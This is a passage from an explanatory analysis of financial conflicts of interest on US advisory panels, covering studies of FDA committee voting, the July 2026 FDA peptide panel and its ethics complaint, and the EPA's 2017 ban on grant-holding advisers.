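The team also ran a simulation 100,000 times, drawing a random vote for each voter with competitor ties. The chance of a yes was the share of voters without ties at the same meeting who had voted yes. If competitor ties made no difference, the voters who had them should have cast about 29.5 favorable votes, and usually between 23.5 and 34.5. They cast 36, only just above that range, and the simulation treated votes as independent even though the voters had listened to one another during the meeting.

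The competitor result is odd because a rival's money should, if anything, turn a voter against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA's screening might have removed people with large sponsor ties but let through those with large competitor ties. They also suggested that people with ties to any company might be friendlier to industry in general. In that case, the tie would reflect the voter's attitude rather than cause it.

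### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014) reached a different result in a much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, which covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug panel meetings from 1997 to 2011. She found that members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely than untied members to vote in its favor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from untied members.

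She reported her results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a member is equally likely to vote either way, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 1.49 raises them to 1.49. The chance of a yes then rises from 50% to about 60%, which is not a 49% increase. The same ratio adds fewer percentage points when most members already support the drug. The last two columns below convert each ratio for two imagined panels.

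| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a yes if untied members' chance is 50% | Chance of a yes if untied members' chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% | 86% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% | 82% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% | 95% |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

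The first two groups might differ for several reasons. A member who consults for the sponsor and its main rival may gain from one and lose from the other whichever way the vote goes. A member with several clients also depends less on any one of them. The two groups may also have differed before they took industry work. Companies may all want to hire a specialist because of her reputation, while a specialist who works for only one company may do so because she believes in its product.

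The two groups may also not differ at all. Based on the published p-values, the plausible range for the true ratio is about 1.0 to 2.1 for sponsor-only ties and about 0.8 to 1.8 for mixed ties. These ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The advisory board figure is larger but very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15. Members of a company's advisory board may have helped to plan the drug's development, so they are also the most likely to have believed in it before the meeting.

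The Milbank Memorial Fund's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* gives some of the study's results by type of tie. Members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers also had greater odds of voting in its favor when they had no ties to competitors. Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds of supporting the sponsor than members with no ties. The idea that money simply buys votes does not explain this last result.

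Eastern Research Group, the FDA's consultant, obtained Lurie's original data and extended his analysis to early 2008. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, this 2009 study found no statistically significant relationship between members' industry ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter had data on far more votes, so she could detect smaller differences.

How a study defines an industry tie can reverse its result. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), a study of FDA drug panels, found a weak tendency for members with ties to vote for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure. On a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than ties did.

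The same study found that after Congress tightened the rules, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often, which was the opposite of what reformers had wanted. The waiver counts suggested that the FDA could manage without many experts with industry ties, but the agency may have filled the seats with people who knew less. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as stronger drugs coming up for review in the same years.

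According to the trade blog Policy & Medicine, a study by Cooper and Golec found that recommendations from panels that included members with industry ties more often matched the FDA's final decisions and investors' predictions. This is weak evidence that those panels gave better advice, because the FDA usually follows its panels and investors try to predict whether a drug will be approved, not whether it should be.

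### What the reviews found

Experts with company ties also give advice outside panels. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combines studies of panel reports with studies of treatment guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, which summarize research without a systematic search. Its search covered work published up to February 2020, and two researchers extracted the data independently.

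Nejstgaard and colleagues found that, across all four types of document, those with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely as those without to recommend the drug or device (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If 50 of 100 documents without conflicts were favorable, about 63 of 100 with conflicts would be, with a plausible range of 55 to 72.

That result is fairly solid for expert advice in general but less so for panels, because the pooled figure combines single-author editorials with reports by panels, whose members can challenge one another. The reviewers also stressed that the separate estimates for each type of document were imprecise and that other differences between the documents could explain the association.

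They also found one study of a professional interest. Guidelines with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, which includes no difference. If the effect is real, a member's specialty can influence recommendations as much as a consulting fee, and it may have done so with the rheumatologists in 2005.

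*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a newer review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, covers 18 studies published from 2006 to 2022, all about the FDA. The evidence linking members' ties to their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. Several found that members' ties became less common after the 2007 law.

The results were much clearer for members of the public who speak at meetings. Those who declared a financial tie were consistently more likely to praise the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Ties did not decline among speakers as they did among panel members.

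Much of this gap probably comes from the companies' choice of speakers. Lurie's four years of transcripts include 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker to a meeting. A company has reason to fly in patients its drug helped, but not patients it harmed. Even if the patients who speak are sincere, the panel hears from an unrepresentative group.

### Patient and consumer representatives

Drug panels also seat a patient representative, who speaks for people with the disease, and a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Few of these representatives consult for drug companies, but many help run patient groups that take drug company money. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 voting study under an earlier name, has since studied how common these ties are. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz,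 2026) covered 234 voting meetings of 12 drug panels from 2013 to 2022, which involved 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives.

The researchers took names and affiliations from meeting records and searched online for other groups each person was active in. They counted leadership roles and repeated involvement, paid or unpaid, but left out roles that lasted less than three months. They looked for drug company donors in the groups' annual reports and on their websites, and counted a donation only if it came in the same year as the meeting.

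At 38.0% of meetings, the patient representative, the consumer representative or both were active in a group that drug companies funded. Patient representatives with such ties attended 25.8% of meetings, and consumer representatives with them attended 17.4%.

Money from the drug's sponsor is a more direct concern. At about 25 of the 234 meetings (10.7%), a representative belonged to a group that had received money that year from the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review. Patient representatives with sponsor ties attended about 7% of meetings, and consumer representatives with such ties attended about 5%. Often nobody disclosed these affiliations at the meeting.

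The rates varied widely between panels:

- For patient representatives, ties to any drug company were most common on the cardiovascular panel, at 52.6% of its meetings. The skin and eye drugs panel had none.
- For consumer representatives, the nervous system panel had the highest rate, 88.9%, followed by the gastrointestinal panel at 66.7%.
- Sponsor ties among consumer representatives were most common on the arthritis panel, at 26.7% of its meetings.

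The figures for consumer representatives on single panels need some caution, because one long-serving person with one affiliation could account for most of a panel's total. The 39 representatives covered 224 meetings, an average of almost six each.

The overall figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company donors in any year for which they could not identify its donors. They also cite an earlier study that found such ties for only 9% of representatives' appearances between 2009 and 2012. That study counted appearances instead of meetings and used a narrower range of groups and sources, so the difference does not show that these ties became four times as common.

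The FDA might know about some of these ties. Its 2016 draft guidance treats active participation in a group with financial links to the sponsor as an appearance issue. The agency can authorize a member with such an issue to take part without telling the public. But members could easily fail to report such a tie. The section of the FDA's form that covers appearance issues, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form, and its instructions do not mention organizations. Its examples, such as gifts of research materials, apply mainly to scientists.

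Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. In *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded*, Millman (2026) reports that Kanter said it was reasonable to ask, given how heavily some patient groups depend on industry. An earlier survey found that 12% of patient groups got more than half their income from industry, though that figure may cover only groups with industry funding.

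Such a group could hardly afford to lose its main donor, but its representative may want a new treatment badly enough to vote for it regardless of the donor's funding.

### Payments that arrive after the vote

All of these studies count ties that existed at or before the meeting. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller and colleagues at the journal *Science* looked at payments made afterward. According to MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers*, they used Open Payments, a federal database of what companies pay doctors, to follow 107 physicians who had voted on FDA panels between 2013 and 2016. The panels had reviewed 28 drugs, according to Science & Enterprise (2018), and 40 of the 107 physicians later received more than $10,000.

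*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 66 of the 107 advisers received money from drug companies, and calls this a "pay-later conflict". BioSpace's *Investigation Examines Big Pharma Payments to FDA Advisers* reports that 94% of the payments came from makers of drugs the advisers had reviewed, or from competitors. Many advisers had also received money from these companies during their service or in the year before it.

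A declaration of interests cannot include a payment that nobody has yet offered. The FDA told *Science* that members must declare a prospective employer but not payments they expect to receive. Even a stricter form would not identify a member who has no agreement with the sponsor but knows that it tends to hire people who have supported it. Barring members from taking the sponsor's money for some years after a vote would address this, but it would also make panel service less attractive to the specialists the FDA most wants.

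Piller's figures do not show that companies were rewarding votes. Drug companies pay many leading specialists, so one would need to compare the panel members' payments with those of similar doctors who had never sat on a panel. It would also help to compare members who voted for a drug with members of the same panel who voted against it. If the supporters later earned more from the sponsor, that would be suspicious, though a company might also prefer to hire doctors who like its product.

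KFF Health News used the same database in *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties* to check a panel that had assessed an Abbott heart device. Ten members had received payments from Abbott or conducted research it had funded, and the FDA had disclosed none of this. The database linked one member to hundreds of payments worth almost $200,000.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

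Disclosure is the most popular remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe it in *The Limits of Transparency* as the one constant across very different policies. The idea is that listeners who know about a tie will be more skeptical of the advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of disclosure in a laboratory with jars of coins. An estimator guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser with better information about the jar suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators learned about that incentive.

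Estimators who knew about their adviser's conflict of interest did not discount the advice enough. Advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimator had been warned. Together these effects can leave the estimator worse off than without disclosure.

Suppose, for example, that a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $19, and the estimator takes off $1 to be safe and guesses $18, which is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24. The estimator, now much more suspicious, takes off $4, but her guess of $20 is $5 too high.

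A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate. One is strategic, as advisers expect listeners to discount the advice and push it further to compensate. The other is moral licensing, the feeling that bias is more acceptable once the audience has been warned.

Listeners may also find it hard to use a disclosure. Cain points out in his dissertation, which has the same title as the 2005 paper, that they would need to know how far the conflict had distorted the advice and then correct for it. But people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated. The phone numbers raised or lowered their guesses, even though everyone could see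 that the numbers were irrelevant. Disclosure can also increase trust, because a doctor who admits to working with a drug's maker may seem honest and well informed.

Some experiments, however, suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce or prevent the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, most biased advisers probably believe what they say. The objection is fair, though Cain is defending his own earlier result.

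In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. FDA panel members have reputations but do not compete for clients in this way.

It is unclear how much of this applies to panels. A panel member's pay does not rise with each listener she persuades, and a dozen colleagues can challenge her if she exaggerates. But votes are harder to discount than arguments, because a member with a financial tie has the same vote as everyone else. When the FDA announces that a member owns $40,000 of a competitor's shares, nobody knows how much to discount her vote.

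Disclosure appears to have done little to change who sat on the FDA's panels. In January 2002 the agency began requiring more detail about members' ties at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that members then gave the required details in at least 94% of cases, a large improvement, but that the rates of ties and recusals barely changed. The policy did not require members to name competitors, and the share of competitor ties with a named company fell from 54% to 1%. Lurie's team linked competitor ties to favorable votes.

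### Influence or selection

Every study of real panels leaves open whether company money changed members' views or companies hired people who already agreed with them.

Even if payments change no votes, a company's choice of consultants can produce a very large gap between doctors with ties to it and those without. Suppose half of 100 rheumatologists like a company's drug, and the company hires 20 consultants, 16 from the half that likes the drug and four from the half that doesn't. If everyone votes as they would have without the money, 16 of the 20 consultants (80%) support the drug, compared with 34 of the other 80 doctors (about 43%). The odds ratio is about 5.4, which is higher than the one Pham-Kanter found for advisory boards.

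The specialists whom companies hire may judge the evidence differently because they understand it better, which makes it harder to tell whether their ties bias them. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on FDA votes, uses a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from the bias linked to their ties. The approach is sensible, but any such model has to make assumptions about how a skilled, unbiased member would have voted.

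Researchers could also follow the same members over time and see whether their votes changed after they began working for a company. This would control for fixed differences between members, such as a generally friendly attitude to industry. But it would not show that the work caused the change, because a doctor might start consulting for a company after its latest trial had convinced her. The comparison could also miss older ties. In the period Lurie studied, the FDA's form covered consulting and speaking only within the last 12 months, so a member whose contract ended earlier could count as having no tie.

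The coin-jar experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenters decide which advisers have a conflict. They make it very plausible that money can bias advice. But the advisers have no career at stake, no patients and no prior opinion on the question, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gap on a drug panel is due to money.

If payments change views, bans, limits on waivers and cooling-off periods should all make panels less biased. If companies mostly hire people who already agree with them, a cooling-off period will do very little, because those people will still hold the same views after their contracts end. A ban would still change the votes, but it would do so by removing one side of a scientific disagreement, which could leave the panel more skeptical than the field as a whole. An agency worried about selection would do better to ask candidates what they have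 already said about the drug and appoint members with differing views.

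## The FDA peptide panel of July 2026

In July 2026 an FDA panel voted to let pharmacies make six peptides that the agency's scientists had advised against. Seven of the panel's voters owned or worked for businesses that sell peptides or other compounded drugs, and none of them voted against any of the substances. The FDA issued no waivers, even though these jobs and businesses were current, unlike many of the consulting ties of 2005.

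Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved and well-tested drugs. The peptides this panel considered were not, but people inject them to heal injuries, build muscle or look younger.

A compounding pharmacy mixes custom medicines for individual patients with prescriptions. The 503A list names ingredients that state-licensed pharmacies may use for this even if no approved drug contains them and no official quality standard covers them.

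### How the panel changed

The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises the FDA on what to add to that list. Its earlier members came mostly from universities such as Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, and they voted against a series of peptides as too risky for patients, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). In 2023 the FDA all but banned pharmacies from compounding the seven peptides that the panel would later consider, along with several others. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, calls himself a "big fan" of peptides and promised to overturn the restrictions, according to PBS NewsHour's *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access to 6 out of 7* (2026).

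The government published notice of the meeting on April 16, 2026. Five of the seven members with ties joined the panel three days later and the other two on May 31, according to a complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group. Whoever chose them therefore almost certainly knew which peptides they would vote on. The panel also had many seats to fill. Two partners at the law firm DLA Piper who attended the meeting write in *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026) that the panel had started out with only three voting members.

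On June 29 the FDA published its list of participants. Reporters quickly noticed that more than half a dozen people on it ran clinics, pharmacies or online businesses specializing in peptides. In the week of the meeting the agency added several more experts, including academics with no connection to the industry.

FDA's final *Meeting Roster* (2026) lists 19 voters, of whom 11 were regular members and eight were temporary. Several temporary members were specialists who voted on only one or two substances, such as a liver and digestive disease specialist for BPC-157 and two neurology experts for Semax. The seven members with ties held a majority of the 11 regular votes. They held seven of the 15 votes on BPC-157 when temporary members were included, so if they voted together they needed only one more for a majority.

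### The staff's objections and the panel's answer

FDA staff recommended against all seven substances. They considered the data on impurities and bacterial contamination insufficient and did not know how likely the injections were to cause harmful immune reactions.

There was also very little evidence that the peptides work. The FDA reviewed BPC-157 as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, and its staff found only one trial, according to *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026). The trial had 46 participants, who took the peptide as an enema instead of an injection, and its results had appeared only as a meeting abstract. The staff found no human studies of KPV. For emideltide, they found a single case report on narcolepsy and two small uncontrolled studies on opioid withdrawal. Those studies injected the drug into a vein, while the proposal was to inject it under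 the skin.

Members who voted yes mostly did not dispute this. They argued that people were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers, and that a pharmacy with a prescription system would be safer. Haleem Mohammed, the chief medical officer of a chain of men's clinics, asked whether he would do more harm by voting no and pushing patients to the gray market, and also cited "medical freedom." RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reported that David Pope, a pharmacist whom the complaint does not list as having ties, wanted to return the decision to physicians and pharmacists.

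Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacology professor at Georgetown University, answered the gray-market argument during public testimony. She asked whether the government would endorse making heroin because it would be cleaner than what people buy on the street, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026). The comparison is unfair to peptides, whose main problem is that nobody knows much about them, but she was right that a large market is a reason to study a product and isn't evidence that it works. Elizabeth Rebello, an anesthesiologist on the panel, raised much the same concern about responding to "market-induced demand" instead of solid science.

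### The votes with and without the seven

Campaign Legal Center reports how each of the seven members voted, so readers can recount the results without their votes. Five of the seven voted yes on every substance. Mohammed voted yes on the five substances for which he had a seat. Asare Christian, who founded a longevity clinic, voted yes on five and abstained on two.

The complaint does not identify the two substances on which Christian abstained, so each recount has two possible results. For example, the panel voted 8 to 6 in favor of BPC-157, with one abstention. If Christian voted yes, the group cast seven of the eight yes votes, and the count without those votes is 1 to 6. If he abstained, the count is 2 to 6.

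The first column of votes below comes from DLA Piper, except for the abstentions on Semax and emideltide, which come from the American Med Spa Association's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Adding Six of Seven Peptides to Compounding List*. The uses come from the FDA's meeting page, *July 23-24, 2026* (2026).

| Substance | Uses the FDA reviewed | Vote, yes to no | Vote without the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
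| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8–6, 1 abstention | 1–6 or 2–6 |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammatory conditions | 8–6, 1 abstention | 1–6 or 2–6 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8–6, 1 abstention | 1–6 or 2–6 |
| MOTs-C | Obesity, osteoporosis | 8–6, 1 abstention | 1–6 or 2–6 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7–4 | 1–4 or 2–4 |
| Semax | Reduced blood flow to the brain, migraine, facial nerve pain | 8–5, 1 abstention | 1–5 or 2–5 |
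| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, chronic insomnia, narcolepsy | 6–7, 1 abstention | 0–7 or 1–7 |

All six recommendations would have gone the other way. For MOTs-C, the roster lists 14 voters but the reported result adds up to 15. The one-vote difference would not change the outcome of the recount.

The gap between the two groups is much wider than it was in 2005. Eight of the 22 painkiller panelists outside the disputed group backed Bextra that year, while at most two of the eight voters outside the disputed group on the peptide panel backed BPC-157. If seven new people had taken the disputed seats, at least six would have had to vote yes for BPC-157 to win. The eight others are an imperfect comparison, though, because they may include some of the academics the FDA added that week, who could have been more skeptical than a typical doctor.

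The panel rejected emideltide, and some members did weigh each substance on its merits, but none of the seven members with ties voted against it. Six of the seven could vote on emideltide. At least five supported it, and the sixth, Christian, either supported it or abstained. Mohammed, the seventh, had no seat for that vote, for reasons not given in the roster. If he had voted yes, as he did on everything else, the result would have been a 7–7 tie.

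### The complaint

On August 13, Campaign Legal Center asked the health department's inspector general to investigate how the FDA had cleared the seven members. The group based its letter mostly on the members' résumés and their companies' websites.

| Member | Position | What the business does, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Alizaidy | Scientific director, Maximus Health | Online pharmacy specializing in peptides |
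| Asare Christian | Founder, Aether Medicine | Longevity clinic that advertises BPC-157 and TB-500 |
| Robert Harshbarger | Pharmacist, Premier Pharmacy | Family-owned pharmacy selling compounded drugs |
| Melissa Loseke | Owner, Re-New Institute | Wellness clinic offering peptide therapy |
| Haleem Mohammed | Global chief medical officer, Gameday Men's Health | National chain of clinics selling peptide treatments |
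| Joshua Starbuck | Owner, Makena Health | Medical practice prescribing compounded peptides |
| Kris Wusterhausen | Founder, the Resurge Clinic | Wellness clinic specializing in hormones and peptides |

The complaint is strongest on Alizaidy. On May 25, six days before he joined the panel, he wrote on the Maximus website that the company was preparing to offer BPC-157 if a legal route opened. The panel's vote was a step toward such a route. On June 3 he published another article there, telling readers to pay attention to the panel. According to the complaint, he did not mention that he was a member.

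The case against Harshbarger, who is also a Tennessee state senator, is less direct. He states in his résumé that he owns no interest in any pharmacy, so the complaint relies on his job at his family's pharmacy. The complaint shows that the pharmacy sells compounded drugs, but not that it sells or plans to sell any of the seven peptides.

Campaign Legal Center argues that all seven needed waivers under the criminal conflict-of-interest law because their employers or businesses stood to gain from the vote. Adding a peptide to the list would open a legal market for companies that sell it.

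Its best evidence that the FDA departed from its usual practice is the same panel's meeting in December 2024, for which the agency issued three waivers. Two went to members who owned shares in companies whose pharmacies did compounding. The third went to a member whose spouse had equity in a company with products in the same area as one of the substances under review. Owning a clinic that offers peptides is surely a bigger stake in a vote on peptides than owning some shares in a pharmacy company.

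An FDA official read a statement aloud on both days. The official said the agency had screened the interests of the members and of their spouses, minor children and employers, had found everyone in compliance with the law, and had therefore issued no waivers.

The statement was based on the interests the members had reported. The FDA generally does not check declarations against other sources, as GAO found in March, so a member could have left something out. Christian's résumé, for instance, states that he has no conflicts to disclose "unless otherwise stated." But the FDA almost certainly knew about the jobs, because it printed most of them next to the members' names on its roster.

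A legal exemption might explain the decision better. Federal ethics regulations exempt some interests that an outside adviser has only through a job, provided the matter affects the employer in the same way as the rest of its industry. That would be consistent with the FDA requiring waivers from shareholders in 2024 and none from employees in 2026. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, so it would be a weaker defense for Loseke and Starbuck, who own their practices. It also might not help Alizaidy, if his company stood to gain more than others. The FDA's statement did not mention any exemption, so this is only a guess at its reasoning.

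The complaint calls the FDA's decision a clear violation of federal ethics law in one place, but only a possible violation in its conclusion. "Possible" is fairer, given what outsiders know. Even so, the FDA should have given the public a better explanation than a statement that everyone complied, and it would have had to publish one if it had granted waivers.

### The case for practitioners

A reasonable argument for putting people who prescribe peptides on such a panel is that they know how patients get these products, what doses they take and what they do when a clinic turns them away. A university researcher who has never prescribed BPC-157 may know none of this. That knowledge matters if the main argument for listing a substance is that it would draw patients away from the gray market. Physicians at the meeting also described the therapies as well documented, presumably based on their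 own practice.

This experience is much less useful for judging whether a peptide works. An injured patient who gets better after an injection might have recovered anyway, and patients who see no benefit may stop coming. Wusterhausen told the panel that "once you've seen the effects of BPC, you can't unsee it," but doctors have believed in many treatments that later failed in controlled trials, which is why the FDA asks for trials.

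The FDA could also have heard from these practitioners without giving them votes. It regularly invites guest speakers, and the organizations that nominate a substance can present their case to the panel. The Institute of Medicine committee had suggested a similar arrangement for members whose own research was under review. On BPC-157, that arrangement would have reversed the result while still giving the panel all the practitioners' knowledge.

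### What happened after the vote

The FDA must still go through formal rulemaking before it can add anything to the 503A list, but Kennedy's office filed an interim policy on October 28 without waiting for that process. Under the policy, the health department does not intend to take action against state-licensed pharmacies, federal facilities or doctors that compound the six peptides (Steinzor, 2026, *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*). The policy requires a prescription for each patient, traceable ingredients, quality testing and safety reporting. The department stresses that the policy is not FDA approval and does not establish that the peptides are safe and effective.

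Kennedy's office issued the policy under his signature, though the FDA had issued the framework for other proposed ingredients. The policy covers only the six peptides that the panel backed and leaves out emideltide. Kennedy agreed with the panel on all seven substances and overrode the FDA's scientists on six. He might have done so without a panel, but the vote let him present the policy as consistent with outside expert advice, which would have been hard if the panel had rejected all seven.

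By law, the health secretary must "convene and consult" a panel before issuing rules on the list, unless he decides he must act sooner to protect public health. A consultation requirement like this is a fairly weak check if the secretary's own department also chooses the panel's members.

White House staff met with four outside groups while reviewing the draft. One was Hims & Hers, a telehealth company whose chief medical officer had urged the panel in July to let pharmacies make peptides. Another was the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which had checked the painkiller panel's ties in 2005.

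The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the vote and block compounding of the peptides. It argues that the department violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Ethics in Government Act when it formed the new panel. The court order that blocked most of Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine panel was also based on the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The petition challenges the choice of members directly, while the complaint to the inspector general concerns only their finances.

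As of July, the FDA planned to bring the panel five more peptides by February 2027, including GHK-Cu, which Alizaidy has promoted on social media. The agency will have to decide again whether he and the others need waivers.

### Money or selection

The recount shows that the seven members decided the results, but not that their financial interests determined how they voted. They joined the panel under a health secretary who had promised wider access to peptides. Most had built their careers on prescribing or promoting these products, and people rarely do that unless they believe in them. Wusterhausen, who was lecturing on BPC-157 a month before the meeting, would probably have voted for it even if his clinic had already stopped selling peptides.

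Strict enforcement of the financial rules could have removed all seven, but the department could still have replaced them with enthusiasts who had no financial stake. Comparing how such enthusiasts voted with how the seven voted would help separate the effect of money from the effect of selection. However, at most two people outside the seven supported each substance, which is far too few for that comparison.

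## The EPA's ban on advisers who held its grants, 2017 to 2020

In October 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from all 22 of its advisory panels. The rule was strict, but it applied only to the EPA's own money, and scientists who worked for companies the agency regulates could still serve. Critics of the FDA, by contrast, had mostly complained that weak rules let people with company money vote. Two courts found Pruitt's ban unlawful in 2020, mainly because he had not explained it properly. By then, the share of academics on the agency's largest panel had fallen from 77% to 50%.

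### The two main panels

The largest panel is the Science Advisory Board, which advises the EPA and committees of Congress on scientific questions of all kinds. By statute, its members must have the education, training and experience to evaluate the technical information they receive. For many environmental laws, the statute also requires the EPA to show the Board any proposed standard or regulation that it shares with another agency.

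The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee is much smaller and has a narrower job. Every five years it helps the EPA review the national limits on six common air pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. The Clean Air Act requires the Administrator to appoint seven members, including a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone representing state air pollution agencies.

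The EPA can reject this panel's advice, but when it proposes certain air pollution rules, it must summarize the panel's recommendations and explain any important departure from them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* (2020). Judges are poorly equipped to decide how much ozone harms a child's lungs, but this requirement lets them check whether the agency followed its outside scientists and, if it didn't, whether its reasons make sense.

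The clean air panel's advice can help a pollution limit survive in court, so anyone who wants weaker or stricter limits has good reason to care who sits on the panel. In 2008, for example, the EPA lowered its main health limit for ozone from 80 to 75 parts per billion, and industry sued. The panel had unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70. The court upheld the new limit partly because of the panel's advice, according to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Injunctive Relief, and Vacatur* (2018), filed in one of the lawsuits against the ban.

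### What the directive changed

Pruitt's directive set out four principles for choosing panel members, and the ban was part of the first, "Strengthen Member Independence". No scientist could serve while leading or co-leading research under an EPA grant, or while in a position to benefit substantially and directly from one. The ban did not apply to state, tribal or local government agencies with EPA grants. The other three principles called for more state, tribal and local officials, more members from underrepresented regions, and regular rotation of members.

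The directive came with a five-page memo, about half a page of which dealt with the ban. Pruitt argued that members should avoid "financial entanglements" with the EPA as far as possible, because a grant could interfere, or appear to interfere, with their objectivity. He did not mention that the EPA had long allowed grant holders to serve, or explain what had gone wrong under the old policy.

The EPA calculated that members of three of its panels had received more than $77 million in direct EPA grants over three years while serving, according to its press release *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity in EPA Science Committees* (2017). The panels were the Science Advisory Board, the clean air panel and the Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on the EPA's research programs.

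That figure is a poor measure of what the members themselves stood to gain. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service wrote a memo for a House subcommittee about EPA grants to advisers, and Physicians for Social Responsibility quoted it in the complaint. According to the memo, the grants typically went to the member's university, and a very small part, if any, became the member's salary. Some paid for national research centers with dozens of students and several professors. Others combined money from several agencies, and the database might list the whole amount, so the memo called it "inappropriate" to add the grants up. The press release gave no breakdown that would answer these objections. Still, a professor can depend heavily on a grant that adds nothing to her salary, because it funds her laboratory and students.

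The EPA began removing advisers soon afterward. In March 2018 it told Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who was helping to review the limits on particulate matter, to give up either his grant or his seat. He kept the grant, and the agency ended his service. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, withdrew from a $3 million grant for research on the health effects of air pollution so that she could stay on the clean air panel.

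Company employees did not face this choice. Those who served as special government employees were still subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, but they could use the same exemption for employees that may have covered some members of the peptide panel. The D.C. Circuit cited an example from the ethics regulations, in which a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials because the standards affect every developer.

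University scientists with EPA grants had relied on the same exemption, and the directive took it away from them alone.

| Scientist | Before the directive | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher with an EPA grant, when the panel discusses unrelated work | Could take part | Had to give up the grant or the seat |
| The same researcher, when the panel discusses her own study | Stepped aside for that matter | Had to give up the grant or the seat |
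| Scientist at a state agency with an EPA grant | Could serve | Could serve |
| Company scientist, when the panel discusses a standard for the whole industry | Could take part | Could take part |
| University researcher with a grant from industry | Could serve | Could serve |

### Is a public research grant a conflict of interest?

The argument for the ban is that these panels often judge the EPA's own scientific work, and a professor whose laboratory depends on EPA money may hesitate to tell the agency that its work is poor. Richard Merrill, of the Institute of Medicine committee, likewise thought a current grant riskier than a finished one because the recipient could fear losing the funding. And if a drug company's grant to a university can disqualify a professor there from an FDA panel, it is fair to ask why a grant from the agency under review should not count at the EPA.

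Congress had raised the issue of advisers' grants before Pruitt did. In a statement accompanying the 2016 budget, it told the EPA to write a policy on scientific integrity for the Science Advisory Board. If the agency chose to use financial measures of bias, it had to consider current and former federal grants, along with members' public statements. Pruitt and others also believed that the panels tended to favor regulation, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*.

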